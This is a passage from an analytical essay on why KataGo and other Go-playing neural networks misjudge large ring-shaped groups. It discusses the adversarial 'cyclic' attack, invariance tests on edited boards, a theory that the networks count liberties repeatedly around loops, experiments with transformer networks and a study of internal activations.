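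Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed individual positions instead of training an opponent. They looked for two extra moves that would make KataGo play badly while leaving the position about as good as before, as measured by win rates from KataGo with 800 visits. They found such moves against KataGo with fewer than 50 visits.

Wang's team objects that this isn't a realistic attack. The move history implies that KataGo itself chose a seemingly poor move on the previous turn, and an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could just make it resign. This objection matters less if the aim is to find flaws rather than win games. A bigger problem is that the method only finds errors that an 800-visit search can correct, and KataGo misjudges rings even with far more search than that. The test will miss any blind spot that the search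 shares with the network.

A person can be a better judge of a program's play. Michael Dennis, one of Wang's co-authors, built by hand the position that inspired the project. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can always win by connecting them, which traps a large white group on the right. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black has to connect those two immediately. A beginner could learn this rule quickly, but KataGo loses 40 percent of the time as Black when it plays against itself from this position.

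Wang's team thinks this happens because Black has to get every reply right over a long sequence. A fairly small error rate would be enough. For example, if White had ten chances to cut and KataGo missed the right reply 5 percent of the time, it would fail at least once in about 40 percent of games. The board shows that, before the ring attack, a person could find a serious weakness by thinking about what a program might get wrong. However, this weakness had no clear connection to rings.

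Exact solutions, where they exist, provide an even better check. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) compared the chess program Leela Chess Zero with endgame tables that give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) similarly compared KataGo with an exact solver for Go endgames. An exact solver can't share the network's mistakes, but so far it only works for positions much simpler than a middle game with a ring in it.

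### Editing a position without changing the answer

Invariance testing compares two versions of a position, so the tester doesn't have to solve it. The tester makes a small edit that doesn't change which groups live, how many liberties they have, what the best moves are or who is winning, then runs the network on both boards without search. The value and ownership outputs should be about the same for both.

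Here is an edit of this kind, with KataGo as X:

```
Closed ring          Open ring

. O . . . . .        . O . . . . .
O X X X X X .        O O X X X X .
. X O . . X .        . X O . . X .
. X . O . X .        . X . O . X .
. X . . . X .        . X . . . X .
. X X X X X .        . X X X X X .
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
```

The two boards differ only in the colour of the stone at the ring's top left corner. The X group has 25 liberties on both. On the right, the two ends of the ring touch only diagonally, so the loop is open, but the O stones inside still can't get out because they also touch the corner stone only diagonally, a pattern players call a crosscut. A real test would place both patterns in a full position, where the surrounding stones determine whether the X group lives.

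If the outputs differ a lot, the network must be wrong about at least one of the boards. Let *y* be the correct ownership value for the ring, which is the same on both boards, and let *a* and *b* be the network's two predictions. Then

$$|a - b| \le |a - y| + |b - y|$$

If the predictions are 0.9 and −0.7, they are 1.6 apart, so at least one is off by 0.8 or more. The tester can conclude this without knowing whether the group lives, but needs to know the group's status to tell which prediction is wrong and in which direction.

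Wang's team made several such pairs for its study of KataGo's activations. In a simple hand-built position, swapping the colours of a few stones breaks the ring without changing the score, the best moves, or any stone's liberties or life-and-death status. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone does the same, except that the score may change by a point. The ring is dead in both positions, whether or not it is closed. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluated the closed and open versions "dramatically" differently, so the outputs alone exposed the fault.

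Another pair contains a ring that is alive. A network that overrates rings will probably classify this group correctly, but for the wrong reason, so the test may show little. Testers therefore need groups that fall just short of surviving. They could also add liberties one at a time and record when the network's prediction switches from dead to alive. If the prediction switches several liberties too early for closed rings but not for open groups, the network overrates rings.

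Wu's edits narrowed down the cause of the misjudgement. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he explained that KataGo's mistake goes away when the ring is broken, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Surrounding an enemy group is common in ordinary games and causes no trouble by itself. Wu also varied eyes, liberties and the status of neighbouring groups while watching the ownership output, and the big errors appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring.

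Simple tests like these are also useful after a repair. In early 2023 Wu posted a downloadable set of ring positions in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* and plotted how successive networks evaluated them. In one subset, every ring should have lived and the predicted win rates should all have been above 90 percent, but they were "all over the place", partly because the new training had made KataGo evaluate many living rings as dead.

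Anyone who can see a program's evaluations can run such tests, even if its network is secret. Tony Wang, the first author of the paper on the ring attack, pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudge ring positions, as KataGo does. Both are strong closed programs, so outsiders could not have examined their activations.

### Changing a rule that should matter

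An output can also be wrong because it fails to change with the input. After the gift attack, Wu changed the superko setting in the network's input for positions in which KataGo gives away two stones. The predictions stayed the same, so the network was not accounting for superko, the rule that made the gift so damaging and decided the result.

This is the reverse of an invariance test. The tester changes something that should affect the answer and checks whether the output changes. The test only works on positions where the change matters. Wu estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, so an unchanged prediction is nearly always correct. Wu already had suitable positions from the attack. Before the attack, a tester could have used a program to solve small corners of the board exhaustively under each rule and kept those where the winner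 changed.

The gift attack was in one way easier to anticipate than the cyclic attack. KataGo's input contains only a few rule settings, so a tester could try them one by one, whereas no such list exists for the shapes of groups.

### Why anyone would have tried a ring

By 2019 it was publicly known that strong programs had trouble with large fights and unusual shapes. A sensible next step would have been to vary one property of a large group at a time, such as its length, number of branches, eyes or distance from the edge. Whether the group closes into a loop is another fairly basic property, and Go players already had a name for one kind of large ring. A patient tester would probably have tried ring-shaped groups within a few weeks.

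But this is easy to say in hindsight. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals used it to analyze games. Apart from Wu's recollection, there is no sign that any of them identified rings as a weakness. Dangerous rings hardly ever occur in ordinary games, so people who look for flaws in those games are unlikely to find this one.

Advice to try everything unusual is too broad to guide testers. In the thread about Pelrine's wins, RobertJasiek recommended this, listing unusual applications of the rules, topologies, ko fights, life and death, tactics, strategies and even hardware failures. His first item fits the gift attack, which Tseng and colleagues published the following year. But the list covers most of Go, so testers couldn't have known from it to look at superko and two sacrificed stones.

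A program could do part of the search. In a simple capturing race without eyes or kos, the winner depends only on the liberties and whose turn it is, so a short script can work out the correct result. The script could generate thousands of large groups with random shapes, open and close loops in them while keeping the liberties fixed, and rank the shapes by how much the ownership output changes. Somebody would still have to include loops among the edits, but that requires much less specific foresight than suspecting loops in particular.

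The test would need very little computation. Evaluating a hundred pairs in all eight rotations and reflections of the board takes 1,600 network evaluations, about as many as KataGo makes for a single move at 1,600 visits. Training the ring adversary, by comparison, took 2,223 processor-days. Most of the work would be making the pairs, which requires someone who understands Go well. Wu needed several hours to make his contrasting ring positions.

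The adversary found the ring without anyone suggesting it, and showed that an opponent could bring it about in almost every game. Testers using edited boards could let KataGo search each one and see whether more visits correct the error, but they still wouldn't know how often a real game could reach such a position. Wu seems to have known that KataGo misjudged rings without realizing how reliably somebody could exploit the error.

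Internal analysis would therefore have added little for someone who already suspected rings, since they could have confirmed the suspicion in an afternoon by testing a few edited boards. To be worth the effort, it would have had to point to rings when nobody had thought of them, or at least rank them above hundreds of other odd shapes, in less than the 164 processor-days that the early adversary took.

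## Why a network might misjudge a ring of stones

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This would give the right answer for groups that branch like a tree, but in a ring the totals would travel all the way around, and the network would count the same liberties repeatedly. Wu published this explanation in early 2023, after the attack. But it relies only on how convolutions work and which positions are common in training, so somebody could have worked it out in 2021.

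### Passing counts from stone to stone

Wu compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone. In each layer, a point receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so information about a liberty ten stones away needs at least ten layers to arrive. The network could count liberties by using some channels for running totals, with each stone adding its own liberties to the count it receives and passing on the result. For example, a stone that receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own to the north would pass a count of 4 to its western neighbour. Other channels would carry counts in the other directions.

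Let *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* be the number of liberties touching stone *i*, and *N(i)* the stones of the same colour next to it. If *m<sub>i→j</sub>(t)* is the count that stone *i* passes to stone *j* at step *t*, starting from zero, then

$$m_{i\to j}(t+1) = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i),\, k \neq j} m_{k\to i}(t)$$

and the total that stone *i* reads is

$$r_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i)} m_{k\to i}(t)$$

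The first sum leaves out *j*, so a stone never sends a count straight back to the neighbour it came from. On a tree this is enough to prevent double counting, because each liberty's count can reach a given stone by only one path.

The ring below has 20 black stones (X) and three liberties, at the top, right and left. Each liberty touches only one stone of the ring.

```
. O O . O O O .
O X X X X X X O
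O X O O O O X O
O X O . . O X .
O X O . . O X O
. X O O O O X O
O X X X X X X O
. O O O O O O .
```

This example assumes 40 passing steps, one for each block of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. If the 20 stones formed an open chain with the same three liberties, every stone would end up with a total of 3. On the ring, the counts go round 40/20 = 2 times in each direction and pick up three liberties each time, so a stone receives 3 × 2 = 6 from each side. Its total is 12, or 13 if it touches a liberty itself.

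This example illustrates the idea and is not a measurement of KataGo. KataGo's input already marks groups with up to three liberties, so the network would have the correct count for this ring. For KataGo to make this kind of error, the ring would need at least four liberties.

Fewer steps wouldn't solve the problem, because no fixed number of steps works for both a ring and a chain with two ends. In the ring, the counts from the two sides meet at the far side after about ten steps, and the total is roughly right. But in a chain of 20 stones, a count needs 19 steps to get from one end to the other.

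In this scheme, a stone on a ring receives the same counts as a stone on an endless chain that repeats the ring's pattern of liberties. Such a chain would have unlimited liberties. To tell the two apart, the network needs other information, such as a record of which liberties it has already counted.

In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader was surprised that KataGo had not properly learned as clear a concept as liberties. Wu answered that two simple concepts fit nearly all the games. One is the number of different empty points next to the group. The other is a sum over the group's stones that never doubles back, with a penalty for empty points that touch the group on several sides. The first is more elegant, but the second takes less memory to compute. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a graph search that doesn't record the places it has visited,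 which works on trees but fails when the graph contains a loop.

The literal recurrence is too crude to be what KataGo does. A solid square of four stones in open space has eight liberties, but the recurrence gives each stone a count of 162 after 40 steps, because the counts circle the square ten times. KataGo would play very badly if it made that mistake. Wu argues that small loops cause no problem because a few layers can recognize them and they occur constantly in training. His explanation therefore requires the network to have learned to correct for small loops but not for large ones.

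### Eyes and liberties

The network could count eyes in the same way, and miscounting eyes should do more harm than miscounting liberties. If a group has 12 liberties and the network counts 16, the error matters only in a race close enough for four liberties to decide. The opponent also removes liberties one at a time, and KataGo's input includes the correct number once only three are left.

A small error in counting eyes can make a vulnerable group look safe, because a second eye makes a group permanently safe. In the toy example, a single eye on the ring would count as four, or as five at the stone that registers it. A network that made this error would evaluate the ring as safe even if the opponent filled every outside liberty, and would have no reason to defend it.

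This would fit the fact that, in the lost games, KataGo's confidence often collapses only one move before the capture. By then, the input has already marked the ring as having three liberties and then two. If KataGo were only miscounting liberties, it should have been able to use those marks to detect the danger earlier. But a group living with two one-point eyes and no outside liberties also has exactly two liberties, so only the mark for one liberty rules out a safe group.

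However, Tseng and colleagues note that their first new adversary differed from the original attack by getting its victim to form a ring with an eye. If the original rings had no eye, counting repeatedly would still give zero. The network would have to be adding up something less definite, such as places where the group might still make an eye. Three places worth 0.2 of an eye each add up to 0.6, and counting them four times gives 2.4, which looks safe. This is possible, but it adds a second guess to the first. The collapse just before capture is therefore only weak evidence that eyes are the main problem.

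### Older results on loops and connectedness

Counting the same information twice is a known problem in belief propagation, a method Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s for computing probabilities in a network of uncertain facts. The method passes a summary of the evidence from each fact to each of its neighbours, leaving out whatever came from that neighbour, as in the recurrence above. This gives exact probabilities on trees, but on a loop a piece of evidence can return to its source and be counted again as if it were new.

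People still use the method on networks with loops because it often works well. Yair Weiss's *Correctness of Local Probability Propagation in Graphical Models with Loops* (2000) showed that with a single loop and facts that are either true or false, the method still picks the likelier answer for each fact, though with the wrong confidence. Miscounting liberties can do more harm, because the Go network has to compare the count with the opponent's, and multiplying only one side's count by four can change who appears to win.

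In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer network can't decide whether a figure is in one piece if each unit receives input from only a limited area. This doesn't apply directly to KataGo, which has many layers. Its 40 blocks can carry information roughly 80 points, which is enough to cross the board, since the two most distant points are 36 steps apart.

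*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2021) examines whether networks learn a general way to decide which points of an image lie inside a closed curve. The paper shows that fairly small networks could in principle solve the problem for any curve, but networks trained on some kinds of curve often failed on others. Recurrent networks, which apply the same step repeatedly, generalized much better when trained on small images.

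Each of KataGo's layers learns its own weights, so a rule that one layer learns for following a chain of stones isn't automatically available to the next. Wu mentions this as one reason the network might settle on a method that works only most of the time. These results make large rings a plausible weak point, but they don't show that KataGo counts liberties by passing them along.

### Wu's evidence

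The best evidence comes from Wu's edited boards, where breaking the ring removed KataGo's error. Wu adds that it makes no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside. This answers an objection in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, which argues that the theory can't be a complete explanation because KataGo solves simpler problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that KataGo solves such problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, as his theory predicts.

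Wu also suggests why training didn't correct the error. Dangerous large rings are so rare that a method that fails only on them is right in more than 99.9 percent of games, and a better method would use up channels that the network needs for other things. Adding ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games dramatically changed its predictions in many such positions within two months. Wu infers that rings had been much rarer than that in earlier training games.

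Wu said he was more than 70 percent confident that he is right in outline, or at least that convolutions and scarce data are together the main reason for the error. He said he had no explicit evidence or confirmation of the counting method itself.

His edits to the board also fit a different explanation. If the large rings that do come up in ordinary games are usually safe, the network may have learned that closed rings live. It could then count every liberty correctly and still overrate a ring's safety. Breaking the ring would remove the error in this case too, so these edits don't distinguish between the two explanations.

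It seems less likely that information spreads too slowly through the convolutions for the network to recognize a large ring, as one commenter in the same discussion suggested. Information can travel 80 points, which is plenty for most rings, and a network that failed to gather all of a ring's liberties should tend to underrate its safety, but KataGo overrates it. Wang's team also tried convolutions that cover a larger area at each step, and the problem didn't improve, though those networks had learned from old KataGo games in which rings were rare.

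### A Go program without convolutions

When Wu proposed his theory, nobody he knew had tried a transformer in Go, and he did not know whether it would do better. A transformer uses attention, which lets information pass between any two parts of the board within a single layer. If rings are hard because information has to travel from neighbour to neighbour, a transformer should have much less trouble with them.

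Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a transformer made for images. It has 16 layers and divides the board into patches of two by two points. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and trained the network only on games it played against itself. They estimate that its rating at 65,536 visits per move was slightly above the highest human rating on record.

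They then trained the original ring adversary against this program for another 409 processor-days. It won 78 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. The adversary tends to produce a crowded board, with its own stones near the edges and a huge ring in the middle. In one game described on *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program completed its ring on move 248 and captured the bait inside on move 255, which is the usual defence. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a second group there. By move 283 the program could no longer save the ring, and it lost the stones on move 335.

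Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. As with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even a low win rate points to a weakness, because the adversary is far too weak to win by ordinary play.

The clearest evidence is a position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black is winning, but over ten trials with 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 percent. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7 percent. The error is much like KataGo's, which breaking the ring also corrects. More search also reduces the error in the original position, where White's estimated chance fell to 6.5 percent at 2,048 visits.

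The 16-layer transformer remained highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, where rings are shorter, and it failed on the 11 by 11 position too. If it had too few layers to follow a large ring, rings on small boards should have caused it less trouble. Tseng and colleagues conclude that slightly more depth probably wouldn't help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

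They also trained a ten-block convolutional network with similar self-play settings. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network easily, so its attack wasn't specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, though not necessarily because they got worse at judging rings. A weak player may save a group by accident with needless defensive moves, as Wang and colleagues saw with KataGo's early networks. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more resistant.

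The experiment in *Vision transformer* shows that a program without convolutions can have the same blind spot. The paper presents this as ruling out convolutions as the root cause, but the result doesn't rule out repeated counting, because a transformer can count repeatedly too.

For each stone in a chain, a network could first add the liberties of the next stone along, then the total for the two stones after that, then for the next four, and so on. After five layers, each total covers 32 stones. This method quickly and correctly adds up a chain that ends within 32 stones, but on a ring of 20 stones it counts 12 of them twice. Attention lets information travel further in one step, but the network still has to keep track of which stones it has already counted.

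The experiment therefore weakens the part of Wu's theory about convolutions. His other idea, that the network counts using a shortcut that fails on loops, could still be right for both kinds of network.

### Changing the network but not the games

Tseng and colleagues' transformer trained on games it generated itself, so it differed from KataGo in training data as well as design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison between two ten-block networks trained on the same million games by strong human players on the Tygem server. One network had only convolutional blocks, while three of the other's ten were transformer blocks.

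They tested both networks on 24 of the games in which the ring adversary had played KataGo. Each network had an ownership output, again on a scale from −1 to 1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. The largest possible error is 4, and a network that output 0, meaning complete uncertainty, for every point would score 1. The convolutional network was therefore confidently wrong much of the time. The hybrid was far better, but on average no more accurate than a network that always output 0.

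Ju and colleagues also had each network play 720 games against the adversary, starting from positions that already contained the ring pattern. The attack succeeded in 70.44 percent of games against the convolutional network and 23.91 percent against the hybrid. Both networks had learned from the same games, so the difference probably comes from their design. The hybrid was somewhat stronger overall, but in the other experiments strength didn't protect against rings.

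This seems to conflict with the results for the pure transformer, but the adversary in these games had only trained against convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well until they trained the adversary further. The hybrid might well lose much more often to an adversary trained against it. The evidence so far suggests that attention reduces the error on the rings that fool KataGo but doesn't remove the weakness.

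### Scarce data and self-play

The human games also help answer whether self-play is a cause. Every program that Wang's team had shown to be vulnerable learned mainly from self-play, and Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely remaining cause now that a transformer has failed too. They suggest that a network that only plays copies of itself may explore too little and get stuck with a bad way of judging groups.

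Suppose the network evaluates a ring as safe when it could be captured. In self-play, the same network plays both sides, so the attacker doesn't attack the ring and the defender doesn't defend it. The ring survives to the end, and the result of the game appears to confirm that it was safe. Search or random moves will occasionally lead to a capture, but not often enough to correct the error. An opponent trained only to win won't necessarily make the same error.

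But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost most of its games from the ring positions. A strong human player would have attacked a weak ring, so the few examples in those games should mostly have had the right outcome. Self-play may make the problem worse, but a network can evidently develop it without self-play. Dangerous rings are very rare in both human and self-play games.

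Rare situations can also cause serious errors when there is no ring to follow. The transformer lost one of its three games against professionals after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening that Ryan Li played against it. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and its developers corrected it by adding positions from the opening to the training games. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions when training their transformer. The gift attack doesn't involve a ring either, and it depends on a rule that almost never matters.

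The number of rings in the training data can't be the only factor, though. The network from the nine rounds of defence had trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. Most of the rings it had seen were the kinds its current and previous opponents made. Ring fights vary in the length of the ring, the size of any eye, the state of the group inside, and the liberties of the groups outside. The network apparently never learned a rule that covers all these variations.

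This would make sense if training favors methods that need little computation and rarely includes positions in which they fail. A few extra examples may then teach the network exceptions without replacing the method. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that a network might learn to defend against rings in the top left corner, then lose that ability as the attacker moves to the top right and the network learns to defend there. Real attacks did move from the corner to the side, but the defended networks could usually still resist the old ones.

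Convolutions, scarce examples and self-play may therefore all contribute. The evidence is strongest for scarce examples, because every network with the blind spot had few varied rings to learn from. But a lack of examples doesn't explain why KataGo overrates rings rather than underrating them, so we still need to know what the network learned instead.

### KataGo's move to transformers

KataGo has started using transformers. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for a May release, announced experimental support for training them. The first official release that could play with them followed on July 29, and KataGo's main training run received its first transformers on August 25. According to the training site, they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. In September, KataGo's developers said that training problems were probably still limiting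 them.

The strongest reliably rated network on KataGo's site is now a transformer. None of these announcements mentions rings. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's developer, lists circular groups, small boards and problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron among the things Go programs still handle poorly.

The new networks would allow a much better test than the 2024 transformer, which was small and had far less training. It would take minutes to run KataGo's last convolutional networks and its first transformers on the same ring positions without search. Both come from a run that has included ring positions since 2022, so if the transformers did much better, this would support Wu's suspicion of convolutions. A good result still wouldn't show that the transformers are safe from an adversary trained against them, and judging by the earlier experiments,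 they probably aren't.

### What the explanations predict inside the network

The explanations have different consequences for KataGo's activations, and some of these also affect its outputs. The table compares repeated counting with two alternatives.

| Explanation | Activations on the ring's stones | Longer rings | More eyes or liberties on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated counting | Counts are too high and keep rising in later layers | Smaller error, since the counts go round fewer times | Larger overcount |
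| The network has learned that rings live | Counts are correct, and a separate signal marks the closed ring | Little change | Little change |
| Too few examples, with no particular method behind the error | No consistent pattern from one network to another | Depends on the rings seen in training | Depends on the rings seen in training |

In the toy example, 40 steps multiply the total by about five on a ring of 16 stones, by four on a ring of 20, and by two on a ring of 40. KataGo's counts would probably level off, because it never has to distinguish 50 liberties from 100, but shorter rings should still produce larger overcounts. The later attack with a very long ring doesn't contradict this, since it beat a network that had already trained on shorter ones.

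How the signal changes across layers would reveal more. A break in the ring can't affect a stone ten places away through ordinary convolutions until about ten steps have passed, though global pooling could be faster. After that, if the network is counting the same stones repeatedly, the total should keep growing on the closed ring and level off on the open one. If it is instead detecting a closed ring, that signal should appear once and then stay about the same.

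Even if the count is higher on closed rings, a researcher would still need to test whether it causes the misjudgment by reducing the count to its correct value and seeing whether KataGo's prediction changes from "survives" to "captured".

Scarce data and self-play are much less informative about the activations. They explain why training left an error in place, but almost any faulty method could be the result. They do suggest looking at positions that are rare in the training games, but a list of these would be very long, and most of them cause no serious trouble.

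### Could theory alone have given the warning?

The facts behind Wu's argument were all public by 2021. KataGo's code showed that each convolution covers only neighbouring points and that the network's input marks liberty counts only up to three. Wu had reported that networks had difficulty counting the liberties of large groups. Statisticians had known for decades that passing totals around a loop can count the same information twice.

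A researcher could have asked how such a network might count liberties and on which shapes that method would fail. The method would undercount the liberties of chains longer than the network's reach, might count an empty point more than once if it touched several stones, and would overcount the liberties of large rings. The prediction about rings specifies a class of positions and the direction of the error, so it would have met the standard for an advance warning, and the researcher could have tested it with KataGo's outputs alone.

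Nobody seems to have published this argument before the attack. Wu, who knew the program best, calls the explanation intuitive "in retrospect". Rings are much easier to recognize as a weakness of a counting method once you know that the program misjudges them. The same reasoning predicts a serious error for a solid square of four stones, but that error doesn't occur, so nobody could have been sure without a test that large rings were different.

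Someone who blamed convolutions on theoretical grounds would also have expected a transformer to be safe, but the 2024 transformer had the same blind spot. Their prediction about KataGo could have been right even though part of their reasoning was wrong.

This kind of warning requires knowing the network's design and something about its training games, but not examining its activations. The activations would have been useful mainly for checking which method KataGo had learned.

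## What comparing activations showed after the attack

Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations only after their attack had revealed the problem with rings. They added the study to the fourth version of their paper in 2023, when KataGo was already training on ring positions. They found two channels, a little past the middle of the network, whose values change a lot when a small edit breaks the ring. The channels are a useful lead, but nobody has shown what they do, and they may only reflect the network's prediction of who will win.

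### The positions

The study used three contrast pairs. In each of the first two, one position had a dead ring and the other had the same ring broken, and many KataGo networks evaluate the two positions very differently. Wang and colleagues built the first pair by hand and left few possible moves so that little else was happening on the board. The second pair came from a game one of them had played against KataGo.

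The third pair came from one of the adversary's games. In this pair, the ring is alive and KataGo is winning. In the actual game, KataGo had just played the stone that closed the ring. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so editing that stone would have changed the game's history as well as the board. The team avoided this by giving KataGo a different last move, a nearby one that didn't affect the fight. They then moved one stone so that the ring was complete on one board and open on the other.

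A fourth pair, from the same game, served as a control. The ring had a gap on both boards, and the edit changed neither the gap nor the state of the game. A channel that reacted to this edit would probably react to many kinds of small changes.

### Nine versions of the network

Wang and colleagues compared nine checkpoints (saved versions) of the 40-block network to see what training on rings had changed. They used the attacked network, four earlier checkpoints and four later ones, spaced roughly 250 million training steps apart. Only the last two had trained on ring positions. The first checkpoint came 1.017 billion steps before the attacked network and the last came 1.020 billion steps after it, so readers can compare the effect of ordinary training with the effect of a similar amount of training that included rings.

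All nine checkpoints come from a single training run, so a channel usually keeps its role from one to the next. The comparison wouldn't work for two networks trained separately, because channel 50 in one would be unrelated to channel 50 in the other.

The team ran each checkpoint without search on the closed ring from the second pair and recorded the activations at the input layer, the 40 blocks (numbered 2 to 41) and the final layer. The largest activation in each layer grows with depth, and it follows a noticeably different curve in the two checkpoints that had trained on rings than in the other seven.

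They then measured how far each checkpoint differed from the attacked network. Let *a<sub>l,c,p</sub>* be the attacked network's activation at layer *l*, channel *c* and point *p*, and let *a′<sub>l,c,p</sub>* be the other checkpoint's. The two main measures are roughly

$$D_l = \frac{\max_{c,p} |a'_{l,c,p} - a_{l,c,p}|}{\max_{c,p} |a_{l,c,p}|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_l = \frac{\max_c \left|\frac{1}{361}\sum_p (a'_{l,c,p} - a_{l,c,p})\right|}{\max_c \left|\frac{1}{361}\sum_p a_{l,c,p}\right|}$$

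*D<sub>l</sub>* depends on the one activation, out of 92,416 in the layer, that differs most. *A<sub>l</sub>* averages each channel's differences over the board before taking the maximum, so it is more sensitive to changes spread across the whole board. Suppose one channel changes by 1 on the 30 stones of a ring and nowhere else, while another changes by 0.2 on every point. The first channel ranks higher by *D<sub>l</sub>*, but the second ranks higher by *A<sub>l</sub>* because the first channel's average change is only 0.08.

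By the first measure, the checkpoints hardly differ up to about layer 11. The last checkpoint then gradually separates from the others. The gap is clear from about layer 16 and more pronounced from layers 21 and 22. By the second measure, all the checkpoints look similar up to layer 21, after which the two that trained on rings separate from the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on rings may have little effect on the early layers, and that the misjudgement happens later, perhaps around layer 21.

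The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The last two checkpoints did change more than ordinary training would explain. But the appendix reports these curves for only one board, which contains a ring. If the networks differ just as much on boards without rings, the change at layer 21 may have little to do with rings. Even if the change is related to rings, the original error could be in an earlier layer. Training on a few ring positions might make the later layers override a bad count without correcting it.

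### Channels M4 and K15

Wang and colleagues also plotted the differences directly, drawing 256 small boards for each layer, one per channel, with brighter points where the activations differed more. In layer 26, two or three boards were bright all over, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15 (apparently grid references in the picture). Some early layers also had channels that changed across the whole board, but the overall differences in those layers were small.

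The first picture compared two networks on the same board. The others compared two boards in the attacked network, and the same channels stood out.

| Comparison | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|
| Attacked network and last checkpoint, closed ring from the human's game | Strong across the whole board |
| Closed and broken ring from the human's game | Strong |
| Closed and broken ring, built by hand | Strong, with the opposite sign |
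| Closed and unfinished ring, group alive | Fainter but clearly visible |
| Control, gap on both boards | Nothing unusual |

The sign depends on whose turn it is. In these two channels, training on rings changed the activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did. The last checkpoint's activations on the closed ring are therefore more like the attacked network's activations on the broken ring.

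The same channels are unlikely to have stood out by chance. Two random draws of two channels from the 256 would match only once in 32,640 tries on average. But three pairs and one control are a very small sample, and the description relies on pictures and gives no numbers for the two channels.

### A signal for the ring or for the winner

These channels change over the whole board, which is a little odd. A ring might cover 30 points, and the network would most naturally store a count of its liberties or eyes on the ring's own stones. If layer 25 shows little difference and layer 26 shows one everywhere, the likely explanation is global pooling, which in Wu's design adds the same number to every point of a channel.

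The differences in the study appear or grow around layers 11, 16, 21 and 26, which are five apart. This spacing would be consistent with the 40-block network pooling every five blocks. That is only a guess, since Wu's 2019 paper doesn't cover this network, but anyone with the network's configuration could check it quickly.

Wu suggests that one use of pooling is to adjust play according to who is ahead. Strong players often choose simple moves when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing, and a network needs information about the whole board to do the same.

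M4 and K15 might therefore represent the predicted winner or the size of the lead, which would explain every row of the table. Breaking a dead ring greatly changes the network's evaluation, so the channels change a lot. The last checkpoint probably evaluates the closed ring more accurately, so it differs from the attacked network in the same way. When the ring is alive, KataGo is winning on both boards, so the difference is small. In the control, nothing important changes. The sign would also depend on whose turn it is, because KataGo predicts the result for the player to move.

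Wang and colleagues say the difference is fainter in the third pair because the group is alive whether or not the ring is closed. The network might also treat the unfinished ring as closed. In games the adversary lost, the team's Go expert found rings with one stone missing and thought KataGo probably still treated them as rings.

The control doesn't help decide between a ring signal and a winner signal, because neither the ring nor the lead changes. A better control would be a pair of boards in which a large ordinary group lives on one and dies on the other, so that the lead changes without any ring. Another would be a pair in which a ring is intact on one board and broken on the other, but KataGo is so far ahead that losing the ring wouldn't change the winner. If M4 and K15 changed only in the first pair, they would be tracking the lead. Wang and colleagues report neither comparison.

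The error can't begin in layer 26. The network computes that layer from layer 25, so if the activations differ in layer 26, they must already differ somewhere in layer 25. Wang and colleagues write that the two channels may not be the root cause, but seem to be the part of the network that the problem affects most. A miscount on the ring's own stones would be easy to overlook in their pictures. Each picture is about 320 points wide and 320 high, and a count on a ring of 30 stones would brighten only 30 points.

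Nobody could have run the whole study before the attack, because the two ring-trained checkpoints existed only after Wu added positions from the adversary's games to the training data. A researcher in 2021 who already suspected a weakness involving rings could have compared closed and broken rings in the existing network. But if M4 and K15 encode the expected winner, that researcher would have learned nothing from them beyond what the value output already showed.

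### Did KataGo represent the ring?

Tseng and colleagues write that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". They infer this mainly from games, in which even networks trained on many rings kept losing to new rings. The earlier study found at least two channels that respond when a player breaks a ring, which at first seems to contradict their claim.

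The statement that the network fails to represent rings is wrong in the strictest sense. If the network could not tell a closed ring from a broken one, it would give the same outputs for both. Its outputs differ, so this was clear without looking at the activations. But a network can fail to represent rings in several weaker senses.

The network may lack a general ring feature. It could respond to some rings from training without having any signal common to rings of different sizes, with different stones inside. This is probably closest to what Tseng and colleagues mean, since they write elsewhere that what their defended networks learned didn't seem to generalize smoothly from one kind of ring to another.

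The network may also miscount, as in Wu's theory of repeated counting. In that case, closing the ring would change many activations, although none would represent the concept of a ring.

Alternatively, the network may count correctly and detect the ring, but wrongly treat it as a sign of safety. Saying that the network fails to represent the shape would then be misleading.

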